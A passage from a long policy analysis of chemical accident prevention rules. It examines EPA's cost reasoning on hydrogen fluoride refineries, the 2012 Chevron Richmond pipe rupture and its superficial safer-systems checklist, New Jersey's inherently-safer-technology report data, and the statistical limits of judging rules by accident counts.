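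EPA, however, infers from the same data that most refineries manage the danger well and that inspectors should concentrate on the few that do not, because only six of the 43 refineries were responsible for 89 percent of the accident costs. It adds that accidents are less frequent at facilities with HF than at those with several other chemicals, such as phosgene and hydrogen sulfide. But people fear HF because a single release could reach many people, which accident frequency does not measure.

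Six refineries had most of the accident costs, but this could happen by chance even if all 43 were equally well run. If each had a 1.5 percent chance every year of an accident costing $200 million, about six would have one within ten years, and those six would account for nearly all the costs. The actual six averaged about $200 million each, against $4 million for the others. EPA may still be right, since it also regards a past accident as one of the best predictors of another. It could check whether the refineries with the largest losses from 2014 to 2018 also had the largest from 2019 to 2023.

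The answer affects the cost comparison as well as inspections. If the six refineries are more dangerous and their losses continue at the same rate, preventing those losses would be worth nearly $400 million per refinery, more than the price of a typical conversion. If they were just unlucky, their expected losses are no higher than other refineries', and there is no reason to convert them first.

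The explosions at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery show how the calculation can leave out a serious accident. On June 21, 2019, a pipe in the refinery's HF alkylation unit ruptured. Escaping propane caught fire, and three explosions followed. One threw a 19-ton piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. The unit released 5,239 pounds of HF. Water sprays caught 1,968 pounds, and the other 3,271 escaped into the air. Five workers had minor injuries. About 117,000 people lived within a mile.

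An insurance consultancy put the refinery's losses at $300 million, excluding lost business and legal claims. The company closed the refinery and declared bankruptcy. It also removed the unit from EPA's programme before its next accident report was due, so the explosion is missing from the 2016 to 2020 data behind the 2024 rule. If it is also missing from the 2026 data, including it would add roughly $34 million a year to the average and lower EPA's break-even shares from 60 and 75 percent to about 54 and 67, which are still high. The larger uncertainty is how to value what could have happened with more HF, a failed water spray or a different wind, because records of actual losses don't include it.

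Refiners and their critics can both cite the accident as evidence. Refiners can say that the safeguards and the emergency response worked, because no one died and residents had to stay indoors for less than two hours. They can add that sulfuric acid is also hazardous, and that a refinery without its own regeneration plant has to move large amounts of it by road or rail. Critics can answer that more than 60 percent of the HF got past the sprays. After the accident, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA require refineries to study safer alternatives to HF.

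The United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, titled its 2013 report on HF *A Risk Too Great*. EPA cites the report in acknowledging that refineries have used alternatives. Refinery workers are closest to the unit and do not receive the savings from keeping it. But they also depend on the refinery staying open, so the union has a reason to care about the cost of conversion that a distant campaigner lacks. Its opposition to HF therefore deserves some weight, though it does not settle whether a particular refinery should spend $300 million.

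### When the money would save more elsewhere

An operator can reasonably refuse an expensive alternative if the same money would prevent more harm when spent another way. Suppose the company with the $150 million retrofit owns ten plants with corroded pipes. Replacing the pipes costs $15 million per plant and removes a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $500 million fire at each. The expected benefit across all ten plants is $10 million a year, or $196 million over 30 years. That is five times the retrofit's benefit for the same total cost. A rule that forced the company to do the retrofit first would leave people in more danger. EPA makes a milder version of this argument when it writes that layers of ordinary safeguards may protect people as well as some inherently safer technologies.

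The argument works only if the company replaces the pipes. Refusing the alternative leaves the company with $150 million, which it may spend on safety, a new product line or dividends. The first thing to look for is therefore a specific project with a budget, a deadline and later proof that the company finished it. The project should also be one the company would not have done anyway. Replacing pipes that the law already requires it to replace does not make up for refusing the alternative. The compensating safeguards that Contra Costa County's staff suggested in 2013 would have worked in a similar way.

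The company should also assess both projects in the same way. It could easily make the pipes look better by counting harm to the public for one project and only its own losses for the other, or by counting 30 years of benefits for one and ten for the other. It should also show who gains. If the pipes are in Texas and the refinery is in Philadelphia, the total harm may fall while the people of Philadelphia face the same risk as before. The company can defend that choice, but the refinery's neighbours have reason to object, and in an honest analysis the company would tell them that their risk stays the same.

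A sound refusal should still be justified when the estimates behind it change by a reasonable amount. For the retrofit, the company would show whether its refusal holds if the disaster is four times as likely as it thinks, and whether the price matches what other plants paid for similar work. A refusal that depends on a 1 in 10,000 estimate being exactly right is weak, since no one can measure such a probability that precisely.

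The best evidence of why a company refuses safer alternatives would come from many of its decisions. If it refuses them because they do little good for the money, it should sometimes adopt expensive ones that prevent a lot of harm and refuse cheap ones that prevent almost none. A company that refuses nearly everything above a certain price, whatever the benefit, is probably protecting its budget. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the company's estimates of cost and risk for the alternatives it adopted and those it refused.

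## Recording the study and checking it

Outsiders can judge an operator's refusal to adopt a safer alternative only if the operator writes down its reasons and somebody with the right knowledge reads them. Neither happened at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, where a corroding pipe burst in August 2012. The company's own specialists had recommended replacing or fully inspecting the pipe for ten years. The refinery had completed the study of inherently safer systems that the local ordinance required, and county auditors had accepted it, but the study did not mention the corrosion.

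### A pipe that thinned unevenly

The pipe was part of the refinery's No. 4 crude unit, which heats crude oil and separates it in a column into streams with different boiling points. One of these, light gas oil, left the column through the 4-sidecut, a carbon steel line that dated from 1976. Sulphur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the pipe wall. Refiners have known about this process, called sulfidation corrosion, since the late 1800s.

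How fast the steel thins depends on what else is in it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's interim report on the accident, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. A line from the 1970s could contain both kinds. Steel with 9 percent chromium (9-Chrome) does not vary in this way and corrodes at about an eighth of the rate of carbon steel, so the Board considers it inherently safer than carbon steel for this kind of corrosion.

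The pipe section that failed was 52 inches long and contained 0.01 percent silicon. The elbow next to it contained 0.16 percent and had thinned much less. Inspectors mostly measured elbows and other fittings, which tend to contain more silicon, so their readings understated how much the line had thinned.

Conditions inside the line had also become harsher. In 1991 Chevron shut down equipment that had been removing hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds. The sulfur content of the refinery's crude rose by nearly 85 percent between 1984 and 2012. Chevron did not formally review how either change would affect the pipe. The oil entering the line also became hotter, going from 625°F in 1992 to 680°F in 2002. The 52-inch section lost about 33 percent of its wall in its first 26 years and another 57 percent in the next ten. If the earlier average rate had continued, more than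 half the wall would have remained in 2012.

### Ten years of advice

The Board counts at least six recommendations in the decade before the fire. 5-Chrome is a steel with about 5 percent chromium.

| Year | What Chevron's specialists advised | What the refinery did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Inspect the line more often, and replace it with 5-Chrome at the 2007 shutdown | Left the 52-inch section in place and never measured it again |
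| 2006 | Inspect the whole line with continuous monitors | Fitted monitors to a stretch that left out the 52-inch section, and they proved unreliable |
| 2007 | Replace the entire line with 5-Chrome | Replaced only the part downstream of the pumps, with 9-Chrome |
| 2009 | Measure every component of high-risk lines, or replace this one with 9-Chrome | Did neither |
| 2011 | Upgrade the line to 5-Chrome, after a review of the whole unit | Did not upgrade it |
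| 2011 | Replace the line with 9-Chrome, on the advice of the unit's inspector and metallurgist | Refused, because the existing readings did not support it |

The 2002 advice came from an inspector who measured the 52-inch section and found that it had lost a third of its wall. Managers praised the discovery as "a save". But the section was not one of the refinery's official measuring points, so under Chevron's guidelines the inspector recorded the finding only as notes, outside the main inspection database. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), explains that the team choosing the work for each shutdown relied on that database. The team therefore decided what to do with the line based on readings from fittings that had thinned less.

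The planning team used a "Framing Document", a list of criteria for accepting jobs. Discretionary work did not qualify without hard data to support it, even when its purpose was to collect that data. In 2007 the team could approve work needed to keep equipment running for ten years. For the 2011 shutdown Chevron cut the period to five years, which made replacement harder to justify. Employees could have appealed to the unit's manager, but none did, and the Board cannot say whether an appeal would have succeeded.

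By 2011, even the favourable readings suggested that the line would fall below its alert thickness of 0.14 inch before the next shutdown, in 2016. An engineer had calculated that one small component needed to be only 0.036 inch thick to hold together. Chevron applied that figure to the whole 8-inch line, lowered the alert thickness to 0.1 inch and kept the line in service. The company did not require several people to review such a change. During the 2011 shutdown, the refinery replaced parts of an adjoining 12-inch branch that had become dangerously thin. The two branches were the same age and made of the same type of steel, but Chevron did not then check the rest of the 8-inch one.

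Asking for measurements before replacing a pipe is reasonable, since a refinery can do only so much work in one shutdown. Each refusal also made sense given the data the planning team had. But no senior manager was responsible for finding out what was missing from the data, and the specialists who knew had no budget and no authority over the decision.

### August 6, 2012

At about 3:50 p.m. an operator found a small puddle under the line. Oil was dripping from the insulation at about 40 drops a minute. Supervisors thought the leak was serious but too small to justify a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department. About 40 people came to the scene over the next few hours. Inspectors told them that recent readings showed the pipe wall was thick enough to last until 2016, so the group suspected a local cause, such as a support rubbing against the pipe, and considered fitting a clamp.

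Firefighters first pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole to find the leak, which may have punctured the pipe. Two of them climbed a scaffold and began cutting away the metal covering. Vapour appeared, and oil-soaked insulation caught fire. Crews put out the flames and knocked off more insulation with water jets, and the leak grew from a drip to a spray. Managers then decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours.

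The pipe ruptured before they could finish. A hot, dense cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, some of whom crawled out along their fire hoses because they could not see. Eighteen escaped before the cloud ignited about two minutes after the release. The other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, got out through the flames in full protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries.

Smoke and vapour spread over the surrounding towns, and officials told residents to stay indoors for more than four and a half hours. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people sought medical treatment for symptoms such as breathing problems, chest pain, sore throats and headaches, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them. Near the rupture, the pipe wall was about 40 percent thinner than a dime.

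The missing measurement had helped defeat the requests for replacement, and it later misled the people standing under the leak. After the fire, Chevron measured all of the roughly 4,600 components in the crude unit that were susceptible to this corrosion and found four that were thinning faster than the pipe around them. This showed that the full inspection its specialists had wanted was possible and worth doing.

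### The refinery's own checklist

Chevron's *Inherently Safer Systems Review* is the nine-page form on which a team recorded its study of safer alternatives for the same crude unit. The form is undated, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board places it in the unit's 2009 process hazard analysis. In September of that year, Chevron's corporate metallurgists warned the refineries about low-silicon steel.

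The form contains 67 questions based on the county's checklist. The team made three recommendations, each beginning with "Consider". They concerned simpler control screens, spill containment for three chemical tanks, and safer ways of taking samples. None concerned corrosion or the metal in the pipes.

| Question on the form | The team's answer | What Chevron knew, or what happened later |
|---|---|---|
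| Use corrosion-resistant materials? | Existing specifications include a conservative wall thickness and an appropriate corrosion allowance | An inspector had found a third of the wall missing in 2002 |
| Operate at a lower temperature to prevent material failure? | The unit already runs at the lowest temperature possible | The inspector had warned that part of the line ran about 100°F above the limit for carbon steel |
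| Minimize off-site impacts? | The unit is at a distance from public areas | About 15,000 people sought treatment after the fire |

A corrosion allowance is extra thickness that the designer adds so that a pipe stays strong enough as it loses some metal. It helps only if the operator knows how fast the pipe is losing metal. It also does not answer the question of whether another material would do better. The team described the existing pipe when it could have compared carbon steel with 9-Chrome, which Chevron had fitted to another part of the same line two years earlier. The team used almost the same sentence to answer two more questions, about stronger walls and about a larger corrosion allowance.

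Some of the short answers were adequate. The crude unit uses no catalyst, for example, so the team had nothing to say about choosing a different one. But the only physical measurement in the nine pages is the external pressure that certain vessels can withstand. When the team ruled out an alternative, it gave no calculation and usually no reason.

The form has spaces for a facilitator, someone from operations, a process engineer and a design engineer, but none for a metallurgist. County guidance said that some questions might need people from outside the hazard analysis team. Chevron used the same team for both jobs, and that team had not listed corrosion as a possible cause of a rupture in the 4-sidecut line. The Board called the analysis superficial and the checklist a "check-the-box" exercise.

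### Why the county's audit missed it

County engineers audited the refinery in February 2011 and concluded that its hazard analyses met the county's guidelines on inherently safer systems. In the Board's view, this approval signaled to Chevron that a minimal analysis was enough.

The Board puts much of the blame on the word "consider" in the ordinance, although the county could also have relied on the duty to adopt feasible systems. A less obvious gap did more damage, because the operator owed detailed reasons only if it concluded that an alternative was not feasible. Chevron never reached that conclusion about better steel. Its team answered that the existing pipe was adequate, and the Board points out that the ordinance required no evidence for such a claim. A company therefore had to explain a decision not to use 9-Chrome only if it had examined the steel.

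The ordinance also did not require anyone to consider inherently safer systems during inspection and maintenance planning, the process through which Chevron's specialists sent their recommendations.

The county's auditing method made these gaps harder to notice. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a draft report on the regulators, describes how county engineers turned each legal requirement into a question in a database. At the plant they reviewed policies, examined records and interviewed randomly chosen staff. If they found a breach, they issued an "ensure" item, which required the plant to fix it. They could also issue a "consider" item to suggest an improvement that the law did not require, but they told the Board they used these too little. The Board found nothing in the county's audit of Chevron about sulfidation corrosion or whether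 the safeguards worked.

There are good reasons to audit this way. Auditors ask every plant the same questions, an engineer who has never run a refinery can use them, and each finding has a legal requirement behind it if the company appeals. Contra Costa Health Services says it cannot pursue matters outside the programmes it has authority to enforce. But an auditor could use these questions to confirm that Chevron had completed a review, not that its answers were true.

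The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls rules of this kind "activity-based" because they "require the mere completion of an activity" and do not focus on whether it reduces risk. The Board prefers goal-setting rules, under which the operator must show that it has achieved a result. In Britain's "safety case" system, for example, the operator submits a written argument that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and specialist inspectors examine it. The Board's 2014 draft report recommended such a system for California's refineries. According to the Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), the final version asked the state to add goal-setting features to its existing rules, and the Board approved it unanimously.

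A goal would have given the county a reason to question Chevron's answer about corrosion. But a team could write "appropriate corrosion allowance" in a safety case as easily as on a checklist. An inspector would still need to know that two pieces of the same line can corrode at very different rates.

The county had at least one other chance to ask. In January 2007, a low-silicon pipe failed in the same crude unit, causing a fire that injured a worker. Chevron wrote to the county that it had upgraded the metal as an inherently safer solution, but the Board later learned that it had upgraded only the piece that failed. If a county engineer had asked where else the unit used the same steel, the county would have learned more than it did from the checklist.

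### Who does the checking

At the time of the draft, the county had five engineers for about 45 facilities. Two had worked in refineries, and two others had chemical plant experience and had taken part in refinery audits. The county had been unable to fill another post for more than three years.

These numbers do not fully explain the failure. Auditing 45 facilities once every three years means about 15 audits a year, or three for each engineer. The engineers had other duties, such as reviewing safety plans, but they would probably have had time to question an answer about corrosion if they had known it was suspicious.

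The federal inspectors had a far heavier workload. EPA's Region 9, which includes California, had six inspectors for 1,137 facilities, or about 190 each, and the Board says in one passage that two of the six worked part-time. They tried to visit each refinery every three years and spent two or three days on a single process. When they inspected Chevron in 2010, they focused on a different kind of damage, high-temperature hydrogen attack, which had just caused a fatal accident at a refinery in Washington State.

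Cal/OSHA spent a total of 150 inspector hours on three planned inspections of the Richmond refinery between 2006 and the fire, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* (2013). Federal refinery inspections under a special programme from 2007 to 2011 took roughly 1,000 hours. After the fire, the state began charging refineries a fee to pay for at least 15 new posts at Cal/OSHA.

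The Board also compared what inspectors earned in 2012 with the pay of the refinery staff they would deal with.

| Employer | Average salary | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery | $187,630 | |
| EPA | $125,000 | 33 percent lower |
| Cal/OSHA | $100,536 | 46 percent lower |
| Contra Costa County | $96,875 | 48 percent lower |

Chevron supplied the refinery figure, and the comparison leaves out bonuses, pensions and other benefits. Even so, an experienced refinery engineer who joined the county would have given up nearly half their salary.

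The county's position has improved somewhat since then. Contra Costa Health Services' *California Accidental Release Prevention (CalARP) Program* lists six full-time engineers, who still audit each facility at least every three years. Contra Costa Health Services' *Accidental Release Prevention Engineer*, a job advertisement from August 2014, offered $7,089 to $8,617 a month. In April 2026, Contra Costa County's *Accidental Release Prevention (Arp) Engineer* offered $11,565 to $14,058 a month for the same job, or about $139,000 to $169,000 a year. Pay rose 63 percent, but whether this has narrowed the gap with refineries depends on how much refinery pay rose over the same years.

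Better pay would help the county hire people who can recognize a weak answer, but it would not be enough. Chevron's own metallurgists had led the writing of the industry's guidance on sulfidation corrosion, and they still could not get the pipe replaced. Expert inspectors would differ from them mainly in having legal power over the refinery.

### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists use the term symbolic compliance for meeting a rule through documents and procedures that do not alter the activity the rule was meant to change. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them to. These structures bring legitimacy whether or not they improve the work. When they interfere with the work, the organization keeps them separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.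 People inside and outside the organization then avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

Lauren Edelman (1992) applied similar ideas to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without stating clearly what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating special offices, policies and procedures, which showed attention to the law but did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Edelman argued that employers have most freedom to do this when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and provides weak enforcement. In *Working Law* (2016), she described how courts came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance.

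Much of the Richmond case fits this pattern. The ordinance relied on open terms such as "consider" and "feasible", and the county audited procedures and rarely fined anyone. The checklist was part of the hazard analysis, but a different team decided what to replace, which is a clear example of decoupling. The county also accepted the completed form as compliance, much as the courts Edelman studied accepted a company's policies. None of this requires bad faith, and the Board does not suggest the team filled in the form to deceive anyone.

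Symbolic compliance fits other parts of the case poorly. Chevron's specialists were trying to solve the problem, and the company did replace part of the line in 2007. Its shutdown planning controlled what the refinery repaired, and it failed because the planners took the absence of bad readings as evidence that the pipe was sound. Symbolic compliance therefore explains why the study was empty, but not why the refinery kept the pipe. If the checklist team had recommended 9-Chrome, the same planners might have refused it for lack of data. But Chevron would then have had to give the county documented reasons, because the ordinance required them when a plant did not carry out a recommendation from its hazard analysis.

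### What written reasons are good for

Defenders of analysis-only mandates can answer that a written refusal has value even if nobody acts on it at the time. It can later show workers, courts and reviewers what the company knew, when it knew it and why it did nothing.

A signed refusal could have helped workers at the Richmond refinery. In November 2011 Cal/OSHA looked into a complaint about another part of the refinery, where employees were worried about corrosion. Employees told the inspectors that managers ignored operators, and one said that anyone who raised a problem a couple of times got "labeled a 'pest'". Cal/OSHA issued no citations. A worker who can give an inspector a signed refusal is in a stronger position than one who can only describe a conversation. A manager who knows that the refusal could be used in a lawsuit may also think harder before signing it.

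Records also help when people leave. The Chevron expert responsible for spreading good practice on pipes and vessels retired in September 2010, and the post stayed empty for four months. Because the metallurgists had put their 2009 advice in writing, the successor was able to recognize, on a visit to Richmond in early 2012, that the refinery was not following it. But the successor raised this only with inspection and reliability staff, not with the managers who could have paid for the work.

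After the fire, Chevron rebuilt the line in 9-Chrome without first documenting a comparison with stainless steel, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. The Board thought stainless steel might have been inherently safer, because it resists sulfidation better and Chevron had used it in a nearly identical unit at El Segundo. Chevron replied that stainless steel can crack when exposed to chlorides, and its choice may well have been right.

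These are good arguments for recording reasons, but they give limited support to the study the ordinance required. The most useful documents at Richmond were inspection notes, metallurgists' reports and maintenance requests, which Chevron produced in its ordinary engineering work. The checklist mainly showed investigators how little the team had considered. Fear of lawsuits can also make records worse, because a cautious company may write a vague answer instead of a frank one.

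The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's remedies mostly call for better records tied to real decisions. The Board asked Chevron for an auditable process covering every inspection or maintenance recommendation that the refinery refuses or postpones during shutdown planning. The process must let the person who made the recommendation take it to higher management. The county now requires plants to analyse whether their safeguards work, under an amendment that the Board accepted in 2018.

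### Signs of a paper exercise

Even a reader who has never worked in a refinery can spot some weaknesses in a study like Chevron's. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it justifies asking for more evidence but does not prove that the study is worthless.

| Sign | At Richmond | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers restate current practice | The team met a question about better materials with a description of the existing pipe | The alternative does not apply to the process |
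| No rejected options with numbers | The team named no other steel and gave no cost or corrosion rate | The figures are in a separate report |
| No dissent on record | The form does not mention the specialists' requests to replace the line | Everyone agreed |
| The people who know the equipment are absent | The form has a space for a design engineer but none for a metallurgist | The team consulted a specialist informally |
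| Identical text | Nearly the same sentence answers three questions | The questions overlap |

Identical text is more suspicious in the studies of different units than in two answers on one form. Two questions on a form may overlap, but two units seldom have the same age, temperature and materials, so an answer that suits both is probably too general to be useful. A designer's name on the attendance list shows that the team invited the right person, but not that it listened to the designer.

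The most revealing check compares the study with documents from outside it. An auditor can ask for the maintenance and inspection requests that the plant has refused in recent years, pick those that would have removed or reduced a hazard, and look for each one in the study. An auditor at Richmond in February 2011 would have found requests from 2002, 2006 and 2007 to replace or fully inspect the 4-sidecut line, none of which appeared in the 2009 checklist.

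## Judging whether the rules worked

Judging a rule requires looking at many plants, because a rule that produced one superficial study, like Chevron's checklist, may still have changed what other plants did. Regulators have counted the changes plants made after their studies and the accidents they had later. New Jersey has published the fullest figures on changes. EPA has used accident figures three times since 2019, and each time its conclusion supported the rule it was writing at the time.

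### What New Jersey's plants adopted

In July 2022 the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection reviewed 91 reports that plants had filed between 2016 and mid-2021. Thirty-seven plants had adopted or scheduled a total of 118 further measures. No plant had eliminated a listed substance as a direct result of its study.

| Sector | Reports | Plants with at least one new measure | Share | Measures | Most at one plant |
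|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 27 | 16 | 59% | 65 | 11 |
| Food (ammonia refrigeration) | 16 | 5 | 31% | 12 | 5 |
| Water and wastewater | 9 | 2 | 22% | 3 | 2 |
| Power | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| Petroleum refining | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 34 | 12 | 35% | 32 | 17 |
| Total | 91 | 37 | 41% | 118 | 17 |

A critic of the rule can point out that no plant eliminated a substance. A supporter can answer that two plants in five found something worth doing, although the state had regulated most of them for many years and no law required them to act. The total of 118 measures is weak evidence for either side, because it includes work that plants had only scheduled, and a single plant in the "other" group supplied 17 of them. The total may also include work that plants would have done anyway. For example, one chemical plant replaced its three reactors with vessels of a newer design,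 which a company might well do when old reactors wear out.

The type of measure matters more than the number. The state names 28 examples, counting each item in its lists separately, and they can be sorted into EPA's four types.

| Kind | Examples the state names | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Removing unneeded piping, removing surplus refinery equipment, pumps without seals, replacing propane forklifts | 4 |
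| Passive | Secondary containment, new reactor vessels, corrosion-resistant piping, better heat exchangers (two entries) | 5 |
| Active | Leak detectors, alarms, interlocks, automatic shutdown, foam and water sprays, an emergency scrubber, ventilation, backup power, computer controls | 16 |
| Procedural | Uniform pipe labels, a staging area for dangerous substances, better emergency communication | 3 |

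Some of these placements are debatable. A pump without a seal has one fewer place to leak, but the liquid is as toxic as before. The Chemical Safety Board regards corrosion-resistant steel as inherently safer, so a generous reader could move the piping, heat exchangers and reactors into the top row, which would make eight of the 28 measures inherent. The 16 active measures would not move.

None of the 28 is a safer substitute for a listed substance, and none is described as reducing the amount on site. Removing pipes may take a little ammonia out of a refrigeration system. Replacing propane forklifts in a chemical warehouse is useful because it removes a fuel and a source of ignition, but it leaves the stored chemicals in place.

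These proportions apply only to the named examples. The state's summary doesn't give enough detail to sort all 118 measures, and a phrase such as "additional leak detectors" may cover several plants. The state also chose some examples because it considered them significant. That makes the lack of large changes among them stronger evidence that such changes were rare, since the state would probably have mentioned a plant that had halved its chlorine.

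### Early reviews and later ones

Most of these plants were on at least their second or third review, so they may have already made the easiest and most valuable changes. Readers can check this against an earlier summary, the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010), which covers 85 reports that plants filed from August 2008.

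The early reports did contain larger changes. Two waterworks replaced chlorine with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A chemical plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and made it on site instead, and another planned to make chlorine on site, which would greatly reduce its stock. A waterworks planned to replace pure ammonia with ammonia dissolved in water. The reports also contained many small measures. The refineries reported labelling valves and revising procedures. One refinery that used hydrogen fluoride judged the substitutes too expensive but said it would investigate a solid catalyst.

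The sector figures need some care because the "other" group grew from 7 reports to 34 while the chemical group shrank from 41 to 27. The state had probably moved some plants from the chemical group to the "other" group. Combining the two groups avoids this problem.

| | Reports from August 2008 | Reports from 2016 to mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and "other" plants with a new measure | 22 of 48 (46%) | 28 of 61 (46%) |
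| Food, water, power and refinery plants with a new measure | 19 of 37 (51%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All plants with a new measure | 41 of 85 (48%) | 37 of 91 (41%) |
| Measures per report | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Plants that eliminated a listed substance | 2 | 0 |

The whole fall in adoption came from food plants, waterworks, power stations and refineries. Those plants first had to do a study in 2008, whereas chemical plants had been required to do one since 2005. The fall is consistent with plants making the easy changes in their first review, but with groups this small it could also be chance.

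The unchanged 46 percent among the other plants is harder to interpret. It could mean that plants keep finding useful work through the study, or equally that they upgrade their controls every few years anyway and list the upgrades when a report is due. To tell these explanations apart, the state would need to know when each plant first planned the work, and whether similar plants in a state without the rule were doing the same.

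Even the totals are slightly uncertain. The rows of the 2010 table add up to 147 measures, not the stated 143, because the table lists ten measures for refineries and the text lists six. A state agency gave EPA a different count of the first 85 reports, with 45 plants and 205 measures.

### Plants that left the register

The two waterworks that gave up chlorine left the state's register because they no longer held a substance the law covered. Plants that leave the register stop filing reports. The 2022 review covered reports from registered plants, so it could easily have missed the rule's greatest successes.

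The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection counted those two waterworks in 2010 because they had filed reports before they left. But a waterworks that filed in 2008 and didn't switch from chlorine until 2013 would appear in the 2010 summary as a chlorine user and would be missing from the 2022 review. A plant with only one listed substance leaves the register when it eliminates that substance, so the zero in the 2022 review is partly a result of the method. The zero is stronger evidence about plants with several listed substances, which could have eliminated one and stayed on the register.

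It is unclear how many plants left this way. Waterworks filed 13 reports in the first period and nine in the second. The missing four may have switched to bleach, closed, merged, cut their stock below the threshold or simply filed outside the dates. The state could find out by tracing every plant on its 2008 register that has since dropped off. Until someone does this, the finding that "none eliminated a listed substance" applies only to the plants that stayed.

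### EPA's comparison of 2019

When EPA rescinded the federal study requirement in 2019, it relied heavily on accident data from New Jersey. It fitted straight lines to the yearly figures for the state and the country from 2008 to 2016. Accidents had fallen by about 1.7 percent a year in New Jersey and by 4.1 percent nationally. Accidents per plant had fallen by 2 percent a year in New Jersey and 3.5 percent nationally. EPA concluded that plants were either considering safer technology without being required to, or considering it to little effect.

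Comparing places with and without a rule is the right approach, and it was more than EPA had done in 2017. A very effective rule ought to have produced a better result than this. But the comparison has several weaknesses:

- **No earlier trend.** The period begins when New Jersey's reviews were already under way, so it doesn't show whether accidents in the state fell faster after the rule than before it. The state had also been pressing plants to reduce risk for about twenty years by then, which may have left less to improve.
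- **Different industries.** EPA added that New Jersey had more accidents per plant than the national average. Refineries and chemical plants had 37 of the country's 81 accidents in 2023, although they are a small minority of registered plants. They make up about a third of the plants in New Jersey's 2022 review, so a higher rate is unsurprising.
- **Departures.** If safer plants leave the register, the average for the rest gets worse. Imagine 100 plants with two accidents a year between them. Twenty careful plants, which account for 0.2 accidents a year, switch chemicals and leave. The total falls by a tenth, but the rate per remaining plant rises by an eighth.

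EPA also looked at how severe the accidents were, because state officials had argued that safer designs might limit the damage without preventing releases. Since 2004, accidents at New Jersey's plants had caused nine injuries, about $23 million in property damage, three off-site hospital admissions and 80 evacuations. All of this except one injury happened in 2008 or later. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the earlier period covers only four years and the later one about nine, and one serious fire could account for most of the damage.

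The other state in the comparison was Massachusetts, whose law aims to reduce the use of toxic chemicals rather than prevent explosions. Its supporters cite a 66 percent fall in toxic waste since 1987. Because the law has a different goal, the state's accident rate is weak evidence about whether studies of accident hazards prevent accidents.

Supporters of New Jersey's rule also used the accident record loosely. One advocacy group told EPA that companies that had refused to adopt safer practices were responsible for 25 percent of the state's accidents. Judging that figure requires knowing what share of companies refused. In the 2010 summary, 52 percent of plants adopted nothing new. If those are the companies the group meant, they had fewer accidents than their share of plants would suggest, and the figure is evidence against the rule.

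### How many accidents a fair test needs

The most serious weakness in the New Jersey comparison is the small number of accidents. Suppose the plants in a state would average ten accidents a decade without a rule, and that accidents happen independently. Some decades would have seven and others 13 by chance. To avoid mistaking good luck for an effect of the rule, a statistician might use a one-sided 5 percent test, concluding that the rule worked only if a count that low or lower would occur less than 5 percent of the time without it.

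With ten accidents expected, the state would need to have four or fewer for the rule to pass this test. Five would be too many, because an ineffective rule would be followed by five or fewer about 6.7 percent of the time. The table gives a rule's chance of passing, depending on how well it really works.

| True effect of the rule | Accidents expected in the decade | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
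| None | 10 | 3% |
| Prevents a quarter | 7.5 | 13% |
| Prevents half | 5 | 44% |
| Prevents three quarters | 2.5 | 89% |

A rule that halved accidents would fail the test more often than it passed. Few safety rules are that effective, and the test would almost never detect a rule that prevented a quarter of accidents, though such a rule would be worth having. Waiting longer improves the odds of detection, but slowly. Over twenty years, with 20 accidents expected, a rule that halved them would pass about 79 percent of the time.

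The example also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the true figure without the rule is known to be ten. In practice, an analyst has to estimate that figure from earlier years or from other states. Such data can still reveal a large effect. The last row shows that EPA would probably have noticed if New Jersey's rule had prevented three quarters of accidents.

### The same data in 2022 and 2026

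By 2022 EPA had accepted that New Jersey's accident numbers were too small to support any meaningful conclusion. The state had between zero and two accidents a year in the industries that EPA's new proposal covered. The agency gave more weight to the Chemical Safety Board, other researchers, case studies and its own technical judgement.

The statistical point was correct, but if there were too few accidents to show that New Jersey's rule had failed, there were also too few to show that it had worked. The case for the 2024 rule therefore depended on expert opinion and on individual accidents. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *A new EPA rule is meant to prevent chemical disasters* (2024), EPA officials said the rule "may have mitigated or prevented" the explosion at Port Neches in 2019. Engineers can often work out which change would have stopped a particular accident. It is much harder to know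 whether the company would have made that change after a study or left the equipment in place, as Chevron did with the pipe at Richmond.

In its 2026 proposal, EPA cited a 45 percent fall in the number of accidents plants reported nationwide, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. In refining and chemicals, reported accidents fell from 65 to 37. EPA takes this as a sign that most plants already have successful safety programmes and that a broad duty to study and adopt safer measures would be an unnecessary burden.

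These numbers are large enough that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Some of the fall came from a drop in the number of registered plants, from 12,396 to 11,510, but accidents per plant still fell by about 41 percent. Late reporting may explain a little more, because some plants update their accident history only when their five-yearly plan is due. In 2019 EPA counted 128 accidents for 2014, and by 2026 that count had risen to 147. If the count for 2023 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 93, and the fall since 2014 will be 37 percent instead of 45.

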